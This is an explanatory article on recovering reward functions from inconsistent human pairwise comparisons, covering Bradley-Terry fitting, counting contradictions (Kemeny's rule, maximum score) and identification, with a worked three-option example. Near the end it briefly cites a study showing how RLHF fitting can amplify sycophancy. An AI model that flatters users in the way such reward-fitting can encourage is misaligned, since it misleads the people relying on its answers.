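# Learning reward from noisy comparisons: counting contradictions, Bradley-Terry fitting and structural estimation

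## What is the problem of learning a reward from inconsistent comparisons?

Learning a reward from comparisons means working out a score for each option in a set from people's answers to the question "which of these two is better?". The options may be chatbot answers, images, robot movements or anything else a person can judge. The score is called the reward, or utility in economics, and a higher score means a better option. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on training language models with human feedback, Lambert traces the word "reward" to studies of animal conditioning, where a reward was a scale of how good an action is. A reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. For a language model, it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

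Learning a reward from comparisons is difficult because the answers contradict each other. A rater (a person who makes comparisons) will sometimes give a different answer when shown the same pair again, and two raters will disagree. Three answers can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no assignment of rewards to A, B and C is consistent with all three. Any method for recovering the reward needs a rule for handling contradictory answers, and the choice of rule affects the reward it recovers.

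### Why people compare instead of scoring

Scores are hard to compare between raters because people use scales differently, and one person's 4 is another's 3. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, scored paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared the same paintings in pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Comparisons don't provide an absolute scale, so the researchers still needed the scores to tell whether the top painting of fifty was good or only better than the rest.

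The format of the question can also change the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an old finding from psychology in which people choose A over B but then give B the higher score. So comparisons, like scores, can misrepresent the underlying reward, though comparisons are easier to give and agree with each other more.

The largest current use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then have raters compare pairs of the model's answers, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward, with a penalty for moving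 too far from where it started. The method is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of paid workers, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, another chapter of his book, that it is unknown how much of such data for the latest systems comes from people and how much from other AI models standing in for them. Companies that run image generators do something similar with the pictures their users pick.

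### A running example

In a simple example, raters compare three answers to the same question. A is full and correct, B is correct but thin, and C is wrong. Their true rewards are 4, 3 and 0, and raters see every pair equally often. One time in ten, the rater is not paying attention and picks at random. The other nine times, the rater follows a logistic choice rule and picks the better answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the reward gap is the difference between the two true rewards. This probability is one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap widens.

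The choice share is the fraction of answers in which one option of a pair wins. Here it equals 0.05, from the coin tosses that land on that option, plus 0.9 times the logistic probability.

| Pair | Reward gap | Logistic rule alone | Choice share with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| B over C | 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 |
| A over C | 4 | 0.982 | 0.934 |

These are the shares that an unlimited number of answers would produce; the shares in a real dataset would vary around them. The researcher has only the last column and wants to recover 4, 3 and 0.

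### Four sources of inconsistency

Some answers are slips, in which the rater misreads, clicks the wrong side or does not read at all. The coin tosses in the example represent slips. They matter most on easy pairs, producing about three-quarters of the wrong answers on A against C but only about a sixth of those on A against B. Similar noise comes from raters who have no view but must answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that inconsistent answers lean in a direction instead of cancelling out. But even answers chosen at random would pull an average towards the middle of the scale, so the size of the shift does not by itself prove their conclusion.

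Near ties are another source of inconsistency. When two options are almost equally good, an attentive rater may still go either way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people return after three days and judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% for pairs they had first called "much" better and 58.6% for "slightly" better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 29 pairs in the "slightly" group it could be chance. The scale also offered "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than reversals. Near ties probably don't explain why about a quarter of the "much better" verdicts did not hold.

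Some differences are large but hard to see. Two answers may read equally well while one rests on a false step that only a careful reader would catch. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the relevant difference is hidden. Both kinds give choice shares near one half, so the shares alone can't distinguish them, but the rater's behaviour may offer a clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) analysed reading records and found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with one another, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among raters who disagreed. This is consistent with re-reading uncovering hidden differences and going back and forth indicating a near tie. However, it is a correlation, and the raters who went back and forth may have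 been given harder pairs.

Last, raters want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of comparisons in which several people had judged each pair. Opinions diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. When the researchers sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, response length was the most common (38% and 44%), while outright errors in a response figured in 14% and 24%. The sorters agreed only moderately about the causes, but the overall pattern is hard to explain as carelessness. More attention from raters would not remove this kind of inconsistency, and there may be no single true reward behind their answers.

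### Contradicting each other, contradicting a reward

From here on, a comparison is inconsistent if its answer contradicts the order implied by the candidate reward being tested. An answer that contradicts only other answers is not inconsistent in this sense.

Suppose one rater in the running example judges each of the three pairs once, with independent errors. The three answers form a cycle in about 7% of cases, but at least one answer goes against the true order in 40% of cases. Most sets of answers that contain a mistake are therefore still consistent. For example, a rater who puts B over A, B over C and A over C is consistent but wrong about A and B. If the answers do form a cycle, every candidate reward contradicts at least one of them.

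In the example, 15% of the answers over all pairs contradict even the true rewards of 4, 3 and 0. Coin tosses account for five percentage points of this, and the logistic rule accounts for the other ten.

Groups can produce cycles even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, one rater might rank three options A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Each ranking is coherent, yet two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's result about majority voting. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of lecture notes on preferences in empirical economics, lists such differences between people, along with noise and irrationality, as reasons why real data break the axioms.

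### Order and gaps

Recovering the order means learning that A beats B and B beats C, without learning the gaps between them, such as whether B is much closer to A than to C. For A, B and C, the rewards (4, 3, 0), (4, 3.8, 0) and (100, 1, 0) all give the same order, so anyone who only has to pick the best option from a list can use any of them.

Knowing the order of the options is not enough to choose between one option and a gamble between a better and a worse one. The same lecture notes compare outputs that are reliably mediocre with outputs that are great 90% of the time and bad 10% of the time. In the example, this is a choice between B for certain and a 90% chance of A with a 10% chance of C. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6, which is higher than B's 3. If B were worth 3.8, B would be the better choice, even though the order of the three options would be the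 same. With B at 3, the gamble and B are equally good when the chance of A is 75%, because B lies three-quarters of the way from C to A. Choices between gambles can therefore reveal the size of the gaps between rewards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem generalises this. If a person's choices between gambles meet certain coherence conditions, those choices maximise the expected value of some reward and determine that reward up to its zero point and unit. Lambert doubts that human raters meet the conditions, since their preferences drift and depend on how a screen displays the options.

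A language model produces its answers at random, and RLHF pushes up their average reward. That average depends on how much better one answer is than another, not only on which is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of one model that wins on two prompts by polishing the style and another that wins on one prompt by removing a dangerous medical error. A count of wins favours the first model, even if removing the error matters more. The paper proves that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always pick the best available model. Training does make a model better on some prompts and worse on others, whether or not anyone has measured how much each change matters. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out prompts through a training run, 27% ended with a worse loss than at the start, while the overall loss fell.

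Their theorem treats each answer as reporting only which response is better. Noisy answers can also carry information about how much better it is. If raters err more often on close pairs, and A beats C more often than it beats B, then the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B. Estimating the size of a gap from choice shares requires an assumption about how errors depend on the gap, and Whitfill and Slocum object to the usual one. A response with one spelling mistake corrected and a response with lethal advice removed would both win nearly every time, so their choice shares would match even though the second correction matters far more. They add that most datasets hold a single answer per pair, so the shares can't be observed.

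### Three ways to recover the reward

Counting contradictions means choosing the reward or ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons. It doesn't require an account of why people err. Each contradicted answer adds one to the count, whether the two options are nearly tied or far apart. Only the order of the options matters, so giving three options rewards of 4, 3 and 0 produces the same count as giving them 4, 3.8 and 0.

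Bradley-Terry fitting, the standard method in RLHF, finds the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. It assumes that raters always follow a logistic rule like the one in the example and never answer by coin toss. The model allows for noise of only one fixed form. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual practice as treating the noisiness of human feedback as a single fixed parameter. The noise scale, which is the size of random error relative to the reward gap, is therefore the same for careful and careless raters, and for plain and hidden differences. The standard fit also does not use reports of how much better the winner was. Lambert notes that some early RLHF projects had raters answer on an eight-point scale but reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training.

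The term "structural estimation" comes from economics. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes structural work as trying to recover from data what generates behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and constraints, rather than only estimating the effect of a cause. For comparisons, this means modelling how a rater gets from the true reward to an answer, including errors, and estimating the reward together with the error model's parameters. Bradley-Terry is a very simple structural model. A richer one might add a lapse rate (the share of answers given at random), a separate noise scale for each rater, or a record of comparison strength, such as a graded label or a response time.

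Each addition raises the problem of identification, which Rawat calls the defining challenge of this tradition. The problem is whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. In the example, A's share of 0.708 against B could come from a reward gap of 1 with 10% of answers decided by coin toss, or from a gap of about 0.89 with none. More answers about that pair alone would not distinguish these two explanations, however many were collected.

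## What does Bradley-Terry fitting assume about error and strength?

Bradley-Terry fitting assumes that raters never choose by coin toss and that all error comes from random noise in how good each option seems at the moment of judging. The error rate therefore determines the fitted reward gap, which shrinks as people pick the worse option more often. Because the model leaves out coin tosses, it returns a gap of about 0.89 instead of the true gap of 1 when given only A's share of 0.708 against B.

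### From noisy impressions to a logistic curve

Suppose a rater's impression of each option i equals its true reward r_i plus a random error, and the rater picks the option with the higher impression. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)). If we define s_i as e^(r_i), the chance that the impression of i falls below x is exp(−s_i e^(−x)).

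Option i wins if its impression lands at some value x and the impression of j lands below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over every x, gives

P(i beats j) = ∫ s_i e^(−x) exp(−s_i e^(−x)) exp(−s_j e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into s_i times the integral of exp(−(s_i + s_j)t) from zero to infinity, so

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))).

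This is the logistic rule from the running example. Ernst Zermelo first used it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the Gumbel argument to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 pictured a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. The noise is typically Gumbel if the strongest stimulus sets the sensation, and Gaussian if the sensation is the average of the stimuli. Gaussian noise gives the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which has a normal curve in place of the logistic one. The two models usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them matters less than their shared assumption that the noise has one fixed size.

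*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead attributes the randomness to which rater happens to get the question. It assumes that each rater has a fixed personal bias for or against each response and always answers the same question the same way. If these biases are distributed across raters like Gumbel errors, the choice shares are identical to those above, so shares can't show which account is right, but asking the same raters again can. In the three-day retest described earlier, people often changed their own answers, so at least some of the noise is within raters.

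### The zero point and the unit

The formula depends only on the difference r_i − r_j. Rewards of (4, 3, 0) and (104, 103, 100) give the same probability for every pair, so no number of answers can tell them apart. Researchers therefore fix the zero point by convention. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, make the rewards add up to zero. In the running example, it is simpler to set C's reward to 0.

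Raters normally compare two language model answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. If an answer to one prompt has a reward of 5 and an answer to another has a reward of 3, the first answer isn't necessarily better.

The noise scale drops out in a similar way. If the Gumbel errors have scale b, the probability becomes 1/(1 + e^(−gap/b)), and doubling both b and every reward leaves it unchanged. Setting b to 1 makes the noise scale the unit of measurement. A gap of 1 then means that the better option wins 73% of the time, and a pool of raters twice as noisy produces rewards half as large for the same answers. Xing treats a common multiplier as harmless, since it preserves the order of the rewards and the ratios between gaps. But it matters in the last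 step of RLHF, where developers trade reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

Choices between gambles depend only on the ratios of the gaps between values. If raters in the running example followed the logistic rule with no coin tosses, fitting unlimited answers would recover the values 4, 3 and 0. It would therefore also recover the correct chance of A, 75%, at which the gamble between A and C is as good as B. Both results would depend entirely on the assumed link between gaps and errors, which Whitfill and Slocum dispute.

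### Reading gaps from error rates

For a single pair, the fitted gap is the log odds, log(share/(1 − share)), where share is the fraction of comparisons that one option wins. When the share is near 100%, a small change in it changes the gap a lot. A share of 99% gives a gap of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. Occasional slips therefore distort wide gaps the most. If one answer in ten is decided by coin toss, no option can win more than 95% of the time, so the fitted gap for a single pair can't exceed 2.94.

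With several options, the method estimates all the rewards together. Suppose raters compared i and j m_ij times and chose i in y_ij of them. Writing σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the log-likelihood is the sum over all pairs of

y_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + (m_ij − y_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i),

and the fitted rewards are the ones that make it as large as possible. Developers of reward models minimise the same quantity with the sign reversed, so that each answer contributes a loss of −log σ(winner's reward − loser's reward). The loss is 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 under the candidate reward, 0.69 if the two are level and 2.13 if the winner trails by 2. Unlike a count of contradictions, the loss keeps growing the further the winner trails.

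### A rater who never errs

Bradley-Terry fitting estimates the gap in strength between two items from how often the rater makes errors, so it can't estimate the gap when the rater is perfectly consistent. If A beats B in all 100 comparisons, increasing the fitted gap always raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum. The loss per answer is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it never reaches zero.

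The same thing happens to a whole ranking. If a rater always puts A over B, B over C and A over C, rewards of (40, 30, 0) and (40, 10, 0) both predict the answers almost perfectly, and multiplying either set by ten makes the fit even closer. The answers reveal only the order, not whether B is nearer to A or to C. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also treats preferences without noise as revealing only the order.

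Lester Ford found the exact condition for a finite fit in 1957. Suppose an arrow runs from option i to option j whenever i has beaten j at least once. A unique finite fit exists if and only if the arrows lead from every option to every other, directly or through other options. In the running example, if one rater judges each of the three pairs once and the answers form a ranking, no arrow points to the top option, so its fitted reward is infinite. The fit is finite only if the answers form a cycle, which happens in about 7% of cases, and then all three rewards are equal.

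Developers can stop the divergence by penalising large gaps or ending the training early. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models whose predicted probabilities drift to 1, and adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum. But the size of the gap then depends partly on the penalty. For example, if a rater gives one answer in favour of A, adding a simpler penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap to the loss produces a fitted gap of 1.6, while a penalty of 0.005 times the squared gap produces 3.4 from the same answer.

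### One label per pair

Data for training reward models are close to this extreme. Sun and colleagues contrast them with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Its 130 chatbots had been in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, which is plenty to estimate a separate score for each chatbot. In reward modelling, the items being compared are single responses, and each usually appears in only one comparison. N responses then give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. If every response had its own free score, the fitted gap between winner and loser would be infinite in every pair, and no comparison would link one pair to another.

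A reward model avoids this problem by computing the reward from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. Suppose raters judge 1,000 prompts once each, always choosing between a full answer and a thin one, and the full answer wins 708 times. If the embeddings differ in the same way in every pair, the fitted reward gap is about 0.89 for all 1,000 pairs, just as if raters had judged one pair 1,000 times.

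So a fitted gap depends on which pairs the embedding represents as alike. If half of the full answers are better by 3 and the other half are no better, and the embedding doesn't separate the two kinds, raters who follow the logistic rule will choose the full answer 73% of the time. The fitted gap for every pair is then about 0.98, which is wrong for both kinds and well below their average of 1.5.

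Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network's errors in the predicted choice probabilities and in the reward gaps shrink towards zero as comparisons accumulate, so it recovers the true reward up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that raters follow the logistic rule and that training comes close to the best available fit. It gives a good reason to share information between similar responses. It isn't evidence for the error model, which it assumes, and it doesn't cover flaws that the embedding fails to record.

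Their bound on the gaps also weakens as one response becomes nearly certain to win, so they conclude that comparisons should be between responses fairly close in reward. Later in the same paper they favour comparing responses to different prompts, arguing that the gaps will be wider and raters will err less often. These recommendations conflict because wide gaps make the order of responses easier to learn, but learning how large the gaps are requires some errors.

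Sun and colleagues would probably reply that the sizes of the reward gaps don't matter much. The order is enough for picking the best of several responses, and an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win could supply it without the Bradley-Terry formula. Their formal guarantee for this argument requires the learned order to agree with more than 85% of the labels. In the running example, even the true reward agrees with slightly less than 85%. The argument also doesn't apply to training that raises a model's average reward, because the sizes of the gaps matter there.

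A model that computes every reward from the same parameters can also rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of this for rewards built as a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights apply to every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall may misrank a unanimous pair if that improves the fit on pairs that are more numerous or whose features differ more.

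### Expected wins equal observed wins

When every option has its own free reward, the fit has a simple characterisation. Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to r_i gives the sum over j of y_ij − m_ij σ(r_i − r_j). At a maximum this is zero for every option, so

Σ_j y_ij = Σ_j m_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

In these score equations, the left side is the number of comparisons that option i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the fitted rewards. The equations depend on each option's total wins and the opponents it faced, but not on which opponents it beat. If the data include A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, reversing all three results changes neither the totals nor the fit.

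If every option meets every other option the same number of times, m, then ranking the options by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. Dividing the equation by m and adding one half to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of i with itself, turns the right side into f(r_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all options j. This function is the same for every option and increases with t, so an option with more wins must have a higher fitted reward.

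An option's average win rate against the other options is called its Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a general version of the result for pairs drawn at random from a common pool. The proof doesn't assume that raters follow the logistic rule, so the result holds however the answers were produced, even when they come from raters who want different things.

In the running example, A wins 82% of its comparisons, B 60% and C 8%, so the fit must rank them correctly. In a balanced design, coin tosses can't change the order if they are equally common on every pair, because the better of two options still wins more often against any shared opponent. The order can change if attention varies from pair to pair, as Xing shows with three items.

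### When no reward reproduces the shares

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The shares in the running example give odds of 2.42 for A over B and 9.79 for B over C, so the odds of A over C should be 23.7. The actual odds are 14.1, so no assignment of rewards to A, B and C can produce all three shares. Xing states that, for any number of options, an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared pairs.

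*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) approaches the same question by considering how a dataset is generated. If the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions, a Bradley-Terry reward always exists. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Shares that fit the model could have come from such a dataset, but the actual dataset may have been generated differently. Creating winners by editing losers is a practical warning sign, because it makes the two strongly dependent.

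Researchers can run the fit whether or not the data pass the test, and Pukdee and colleagues work out what it converges to. They show that the expected loss equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones, averaged over the pairs that raters compared. This divergence measures how much worse the fitted probabilities predict the choices than the true ones would, and it is zero only when the two agree. The constant doesn't depend on the reward, so minimising the loss finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence. Mathematicians call this a projection of the data onto the model. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the frequent pairs have the most influence on the result.

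They checked this in a simulation with 16 items by distorting a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities without changing its projection. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards fitted to the original and distorted data were both close to the same target. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the distorted data. More data brought the fit closer to its target, but the target couldn't reproduce the distorted probabilities.

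### The fit of the running example

When raters compare the three pairs equally often, the fit converges to about A = 2.92, B = 2.11 and C = 0.

| Pair | True gap | Gap from that pair alone | Fitted gap | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| B over C | 3 | 2.28 | 2.11 | 0.907 | 0.892 |
| A over C | 4 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 0.934 | 0.949 |

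All three fitted shares differ from the observed shares by the same 1.5 percentage points. The score equations require each option's errors to cancel out, and each option appears in only two pairs, so the errors must be equal in size.

The fitted order is right, but the gap between A and B has shrunk by 19%, the gap between B and C by 30%, and the gap between A and C by 27%. If all the gaps had shrunk by the same percentage, only the unit of reward would have changed. Because they shrank unevenly, the fit places B about 72% of the way from C to A instead of the true 75%. The fitted reward therefore ranks a gamble with a 73% chance of A and a 27% chance of C above B, although the gamble is worse than B under the true reward.

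The poor fit would be hard to notice because the misfit is only about 0.002 bits per comparison, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena and found a misfit of 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. There were still enough votes to reject every possible set of scores at the 1% level. We can't tell from a misfit of this size whether the fitted gaps between those chatbots are accurate or off by 20% or 30%.

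The result also depends on which pairs the raters saw. In the table below, only the choice of pairs changes; the raters' behaviour stays the same and the number of answers is unlimited.

| Pairs compared | A | B | C | Chance of A that makes the gamble equal to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 4 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| All three, equally often | 2.92 | 2.11 | 0 | 72% |
| A–B and B–C only | 3.17 | 2.28 | 0 | 72% |
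| A–B and A–C only | 2.65 | 1.76 | 0 | 67% |
| B–C and A–C only | 2.65 | 2.28 | 0 | 86% |

With only two pairs there is no cycle, so the fit matches the shares perfectly in each of the last three rows, including the one with the worst answer in the table, 86%. Near-duplicate responses can also shift the result, because they change how often each kind of pair appears. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley-Terry fitting is not robust to them. Fitting can even change the sign of an average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four responses, two of each kind, for which the raters' log-odds favour the first kind on average but the fitted rewards favour the second.

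The choice of pairs also affects sampling error, even when the model is correct. Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire between two options. Their bound on the error in the fitted gap between two options depends mainly on the resistance between them, which is low when many short chains of comparisons connect them. The bound also includes a term for how well connected the whole network is.

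Pukdee and colleagues looked for a similar effect in real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, with 82.2% accuracy. The model trained on SHP came second, with 78.4%. SHP's comparisons covered the differences in the test set most thoroughly, but its fitted gaps were the smallest. The other two collections, which focused largely on safety, had wider gaps and poorer coverage, and their models reached 74.0% and 74.8%. Four collections are too few to separate the effect of coverage from other differences between them, but the ranking is what we would expect if a reward model is least reliable on the kinds of pairs its raters seldom saw.

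## What does counting inconsistent comparisons recover?

Counting inconsistent comparisons recovers the order of the options if the better option in each pair wins more than half of that pair's comparisons. Unlike Bradley-Terry fitting, it doesn't assume a formula linking the reward gap to the error rate. But for a plain list of options, it gives no information about the size of the reward gaps, and finding the order with the fewest contradictions can take too much computation to be practical.

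### Counting for a ranking

For a fixed list of options, counting inconsistent comparisons is Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Computer scientists call the same problem minimum feedback arc set. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison and rank the options from best to worst, the inconsistent comparisons are the arrows that point up the ranking. These arrows form a feedback arc set, meaning that deleting them leaves no cycles, and Kemeny's rule amounts to finding the smallest such set.

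The three options in the running example have six possible rankings. With unlimited answers spread evenly over the three pairs, the counts are as follows.

| Ranking, best first | Share of answers contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 15.0% |
| B, A, C | 28.9% |
| A, C, B | 42.2% |
| B, C, A | 57.8% |
| C, A, B | 71.1% |
| C, B, A | 85.0% |

The true order has the fewest inconsistent comparisons. Swapping A and B raises the inconsistent share by 13.9 percentage points, because A wins 70.8% of their comparisons, B wins 29.2%, and a third of all the answers compare these two.

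Every reward with this order contradicts the same 15.0% of answers, so more comparisons of these three pairs would not reveal the gaps.

### Counting for a reward function

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the corresponding method is the maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975. It finds the weights that correctly predict the most choices, and therefore contradict the fewest.

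Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted winner, so counting inconsistent comparisons can't recover the unit of reward. Researchers therefore fix the overall size of the weights and estimate only their ratios, such as one point of accuracy being worth two points of brevity. These ratios are enough to determine how the reward gap between any two responses compares with the gap between any other two.

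Choices between B and a gamble on A or C work the same way. Each candidate reward implies a switching point, the chance of A above which the gamble is better than B. Under the true rewards, the switching point is 75%. If raters choose the option with the higher expected reward more often than not, the count of inconsistent comparisons is lowest when the switching point is 75%. Counting would therefore place B 75% of the way from C to A without assuming a logistic rule, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit to ordinary comparisons placed it 72% of the way.

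This works only if the comparisons are varied enough. If raters saw only gambles with a 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% chance of A, every switching point between 70% and 80% would give the same count. It also works only if raters judge gambles by their expected reward, which they may not do.

### When the better option usually wins

Suppose raters compare options i and j a total of m_ij times, and the better option wins a share p_ij of those comparisons. Ranking the two correctly contradicts m_ij(1 − p_ij) answers, while reversing them contradicts m_ij p_ij. Each reversed pair therefore adds m_ij(2p_ij − 1) contradictions. If p_ij is above one half for every pair, this number is positive, so no ranking has a lower count than the true one.

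The argument doesn't depend on how p_ij varies with the reward gap, so the noise can be logistic or Gaussian and can differ from pair to pair. Coin tosses bring a share closer to one half but can't push it below one half.

Bradley-Terry fitting is more sensitive to such differences. Suppose A is very long, and raters decide by coin toss in 60% of comparisons involving A, but still in only 10% of comparisons between B and C. A then beats B 59.2% of the time and C 69.3% of the time, while B still beats C 90.7% of the time. B's average win rate is 65.7%, and A's is 64.3%. When raters see every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry order follows these averages, so the fit puts B first. Counting puts A first, because the order A, B, C contradicts 26.9% of answers and the order B, A, C contradicts 33.1%.

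Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example that no formula based only on the reward gap between two options can fit. Four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they rank in the same order for comfort. Buyers always choose the more efficient car if the difference is at least 10, and otherwise choose by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6/8 of comparisons and car 3 beats car 4 in 5/8, so the reward gap between cars 1 and 2 should be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to each shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 should be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 only 7/8 of the time, while car 2 always beats car 4. Counting still ranks the cars correctly,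 since each car usually beats the ones below it. The paper also cites several experiments in which real choices didn't fit such models.

The majority condition can fail when raters tend to make the same error. If an answer is well written but contains a false step that 60% of raters miss, those raters may prefer it to a plainer answer that is correct. If they do, counting ranks the wrong answer higher, and collecting more comparisons makes that result more certain. Bradley-Terry fitting also ranks the wrong answer higher when the data include only those two answers.

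Counting contradictions can also fail to order two options that raters never compare directly. If raters compare A with B and A with C but never B with C, the orders A, B, C and A, C, B contradict the same answers. Bradley-Terry fitting can still rank B above C from these data, because A beats B by a smaller margin than it beats C. That inference is correct in the running example, but it depends on the assumed relationship between reward gaps and error rates.

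### When no pair comes up twice

Data for reward models often contain only one answer per pair, so raters' majority choice on each pair can't be observed. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study this situation in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. An experimenter draws pairs at random from a continuous range of options, such as gambles or bundles of goods, so the same pair almost never comes up twice. A person chooses the option they truly prefer with a probability above one half, and that probability can vary in any way between pairs. The experimenter then picks, from a chosen class of preferences, the one that contradicts the fewest choices. This estimator converges to the person's true preference, even though the experimenter doesn't know how likely errors are or how often each kind of pair appears.

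Since no pair has a majority of its own, the estimator has to rely on comparisons of similar pairs. The theorem therefore assumes that preferences are continuous, so that a small change in two options doesn't reverse a clear preference. It also rules out wide regions of indifference. Without that condition, a reward that rated every option equally would have a perfect score, because no choice contradicts a tie.

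The class of preferences must also be closed, meaning that a sequence of allowed preferences can't converge to a forbidden one. Chambers and colleagues show why with a person who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1. A candidate reward could rate 0 as highly as 1, fall steeply to a low point just above 0 and then rise again until 1. For any finite set of choices among numbers above 0, the low point can be close enough to 0 that this reward agrees with every choice, even though it is wrong about 0.

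A flexible enough class of rewards can often fit any finite set of choices perfectly, including the errors. The closedness condition ensures that this overfitting disappears in the limit. The theorem applies to a neural network trained on one answer per pair only if the set of rewards the network can represent meets these conditions. The proof also covers only the reward with the fewest inconsistent comparisons, which training may not find.

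### How quickly the estimate improves

The shape of the noise doesn't change what counting converges to, but it does affect how fast. In the gamble example, suppose the chance of A varies evenly from 0 to 100% over n comparisons, and the estimated switching point is wrong by a small amount d. About nd comparisons fall between the estimated and true switching points, and only those can reveal the error. These are near ties, so the better option wins only slightly more than half the time, by a margin roughly proportional to d. The wrong switching point therefore adds, on average, a number of contradictions roughly proportional to nd².

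Chance variation in nd answers is about √(nd). The error can be detected when nd² exceeds √(nd), which happens when d is larger than about n^(−1/3). Jeankyun Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that the maximum score estimator converges at this cube-root rate. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons, compared with 100 times for Bradley-Terry fitting when its model is correct.

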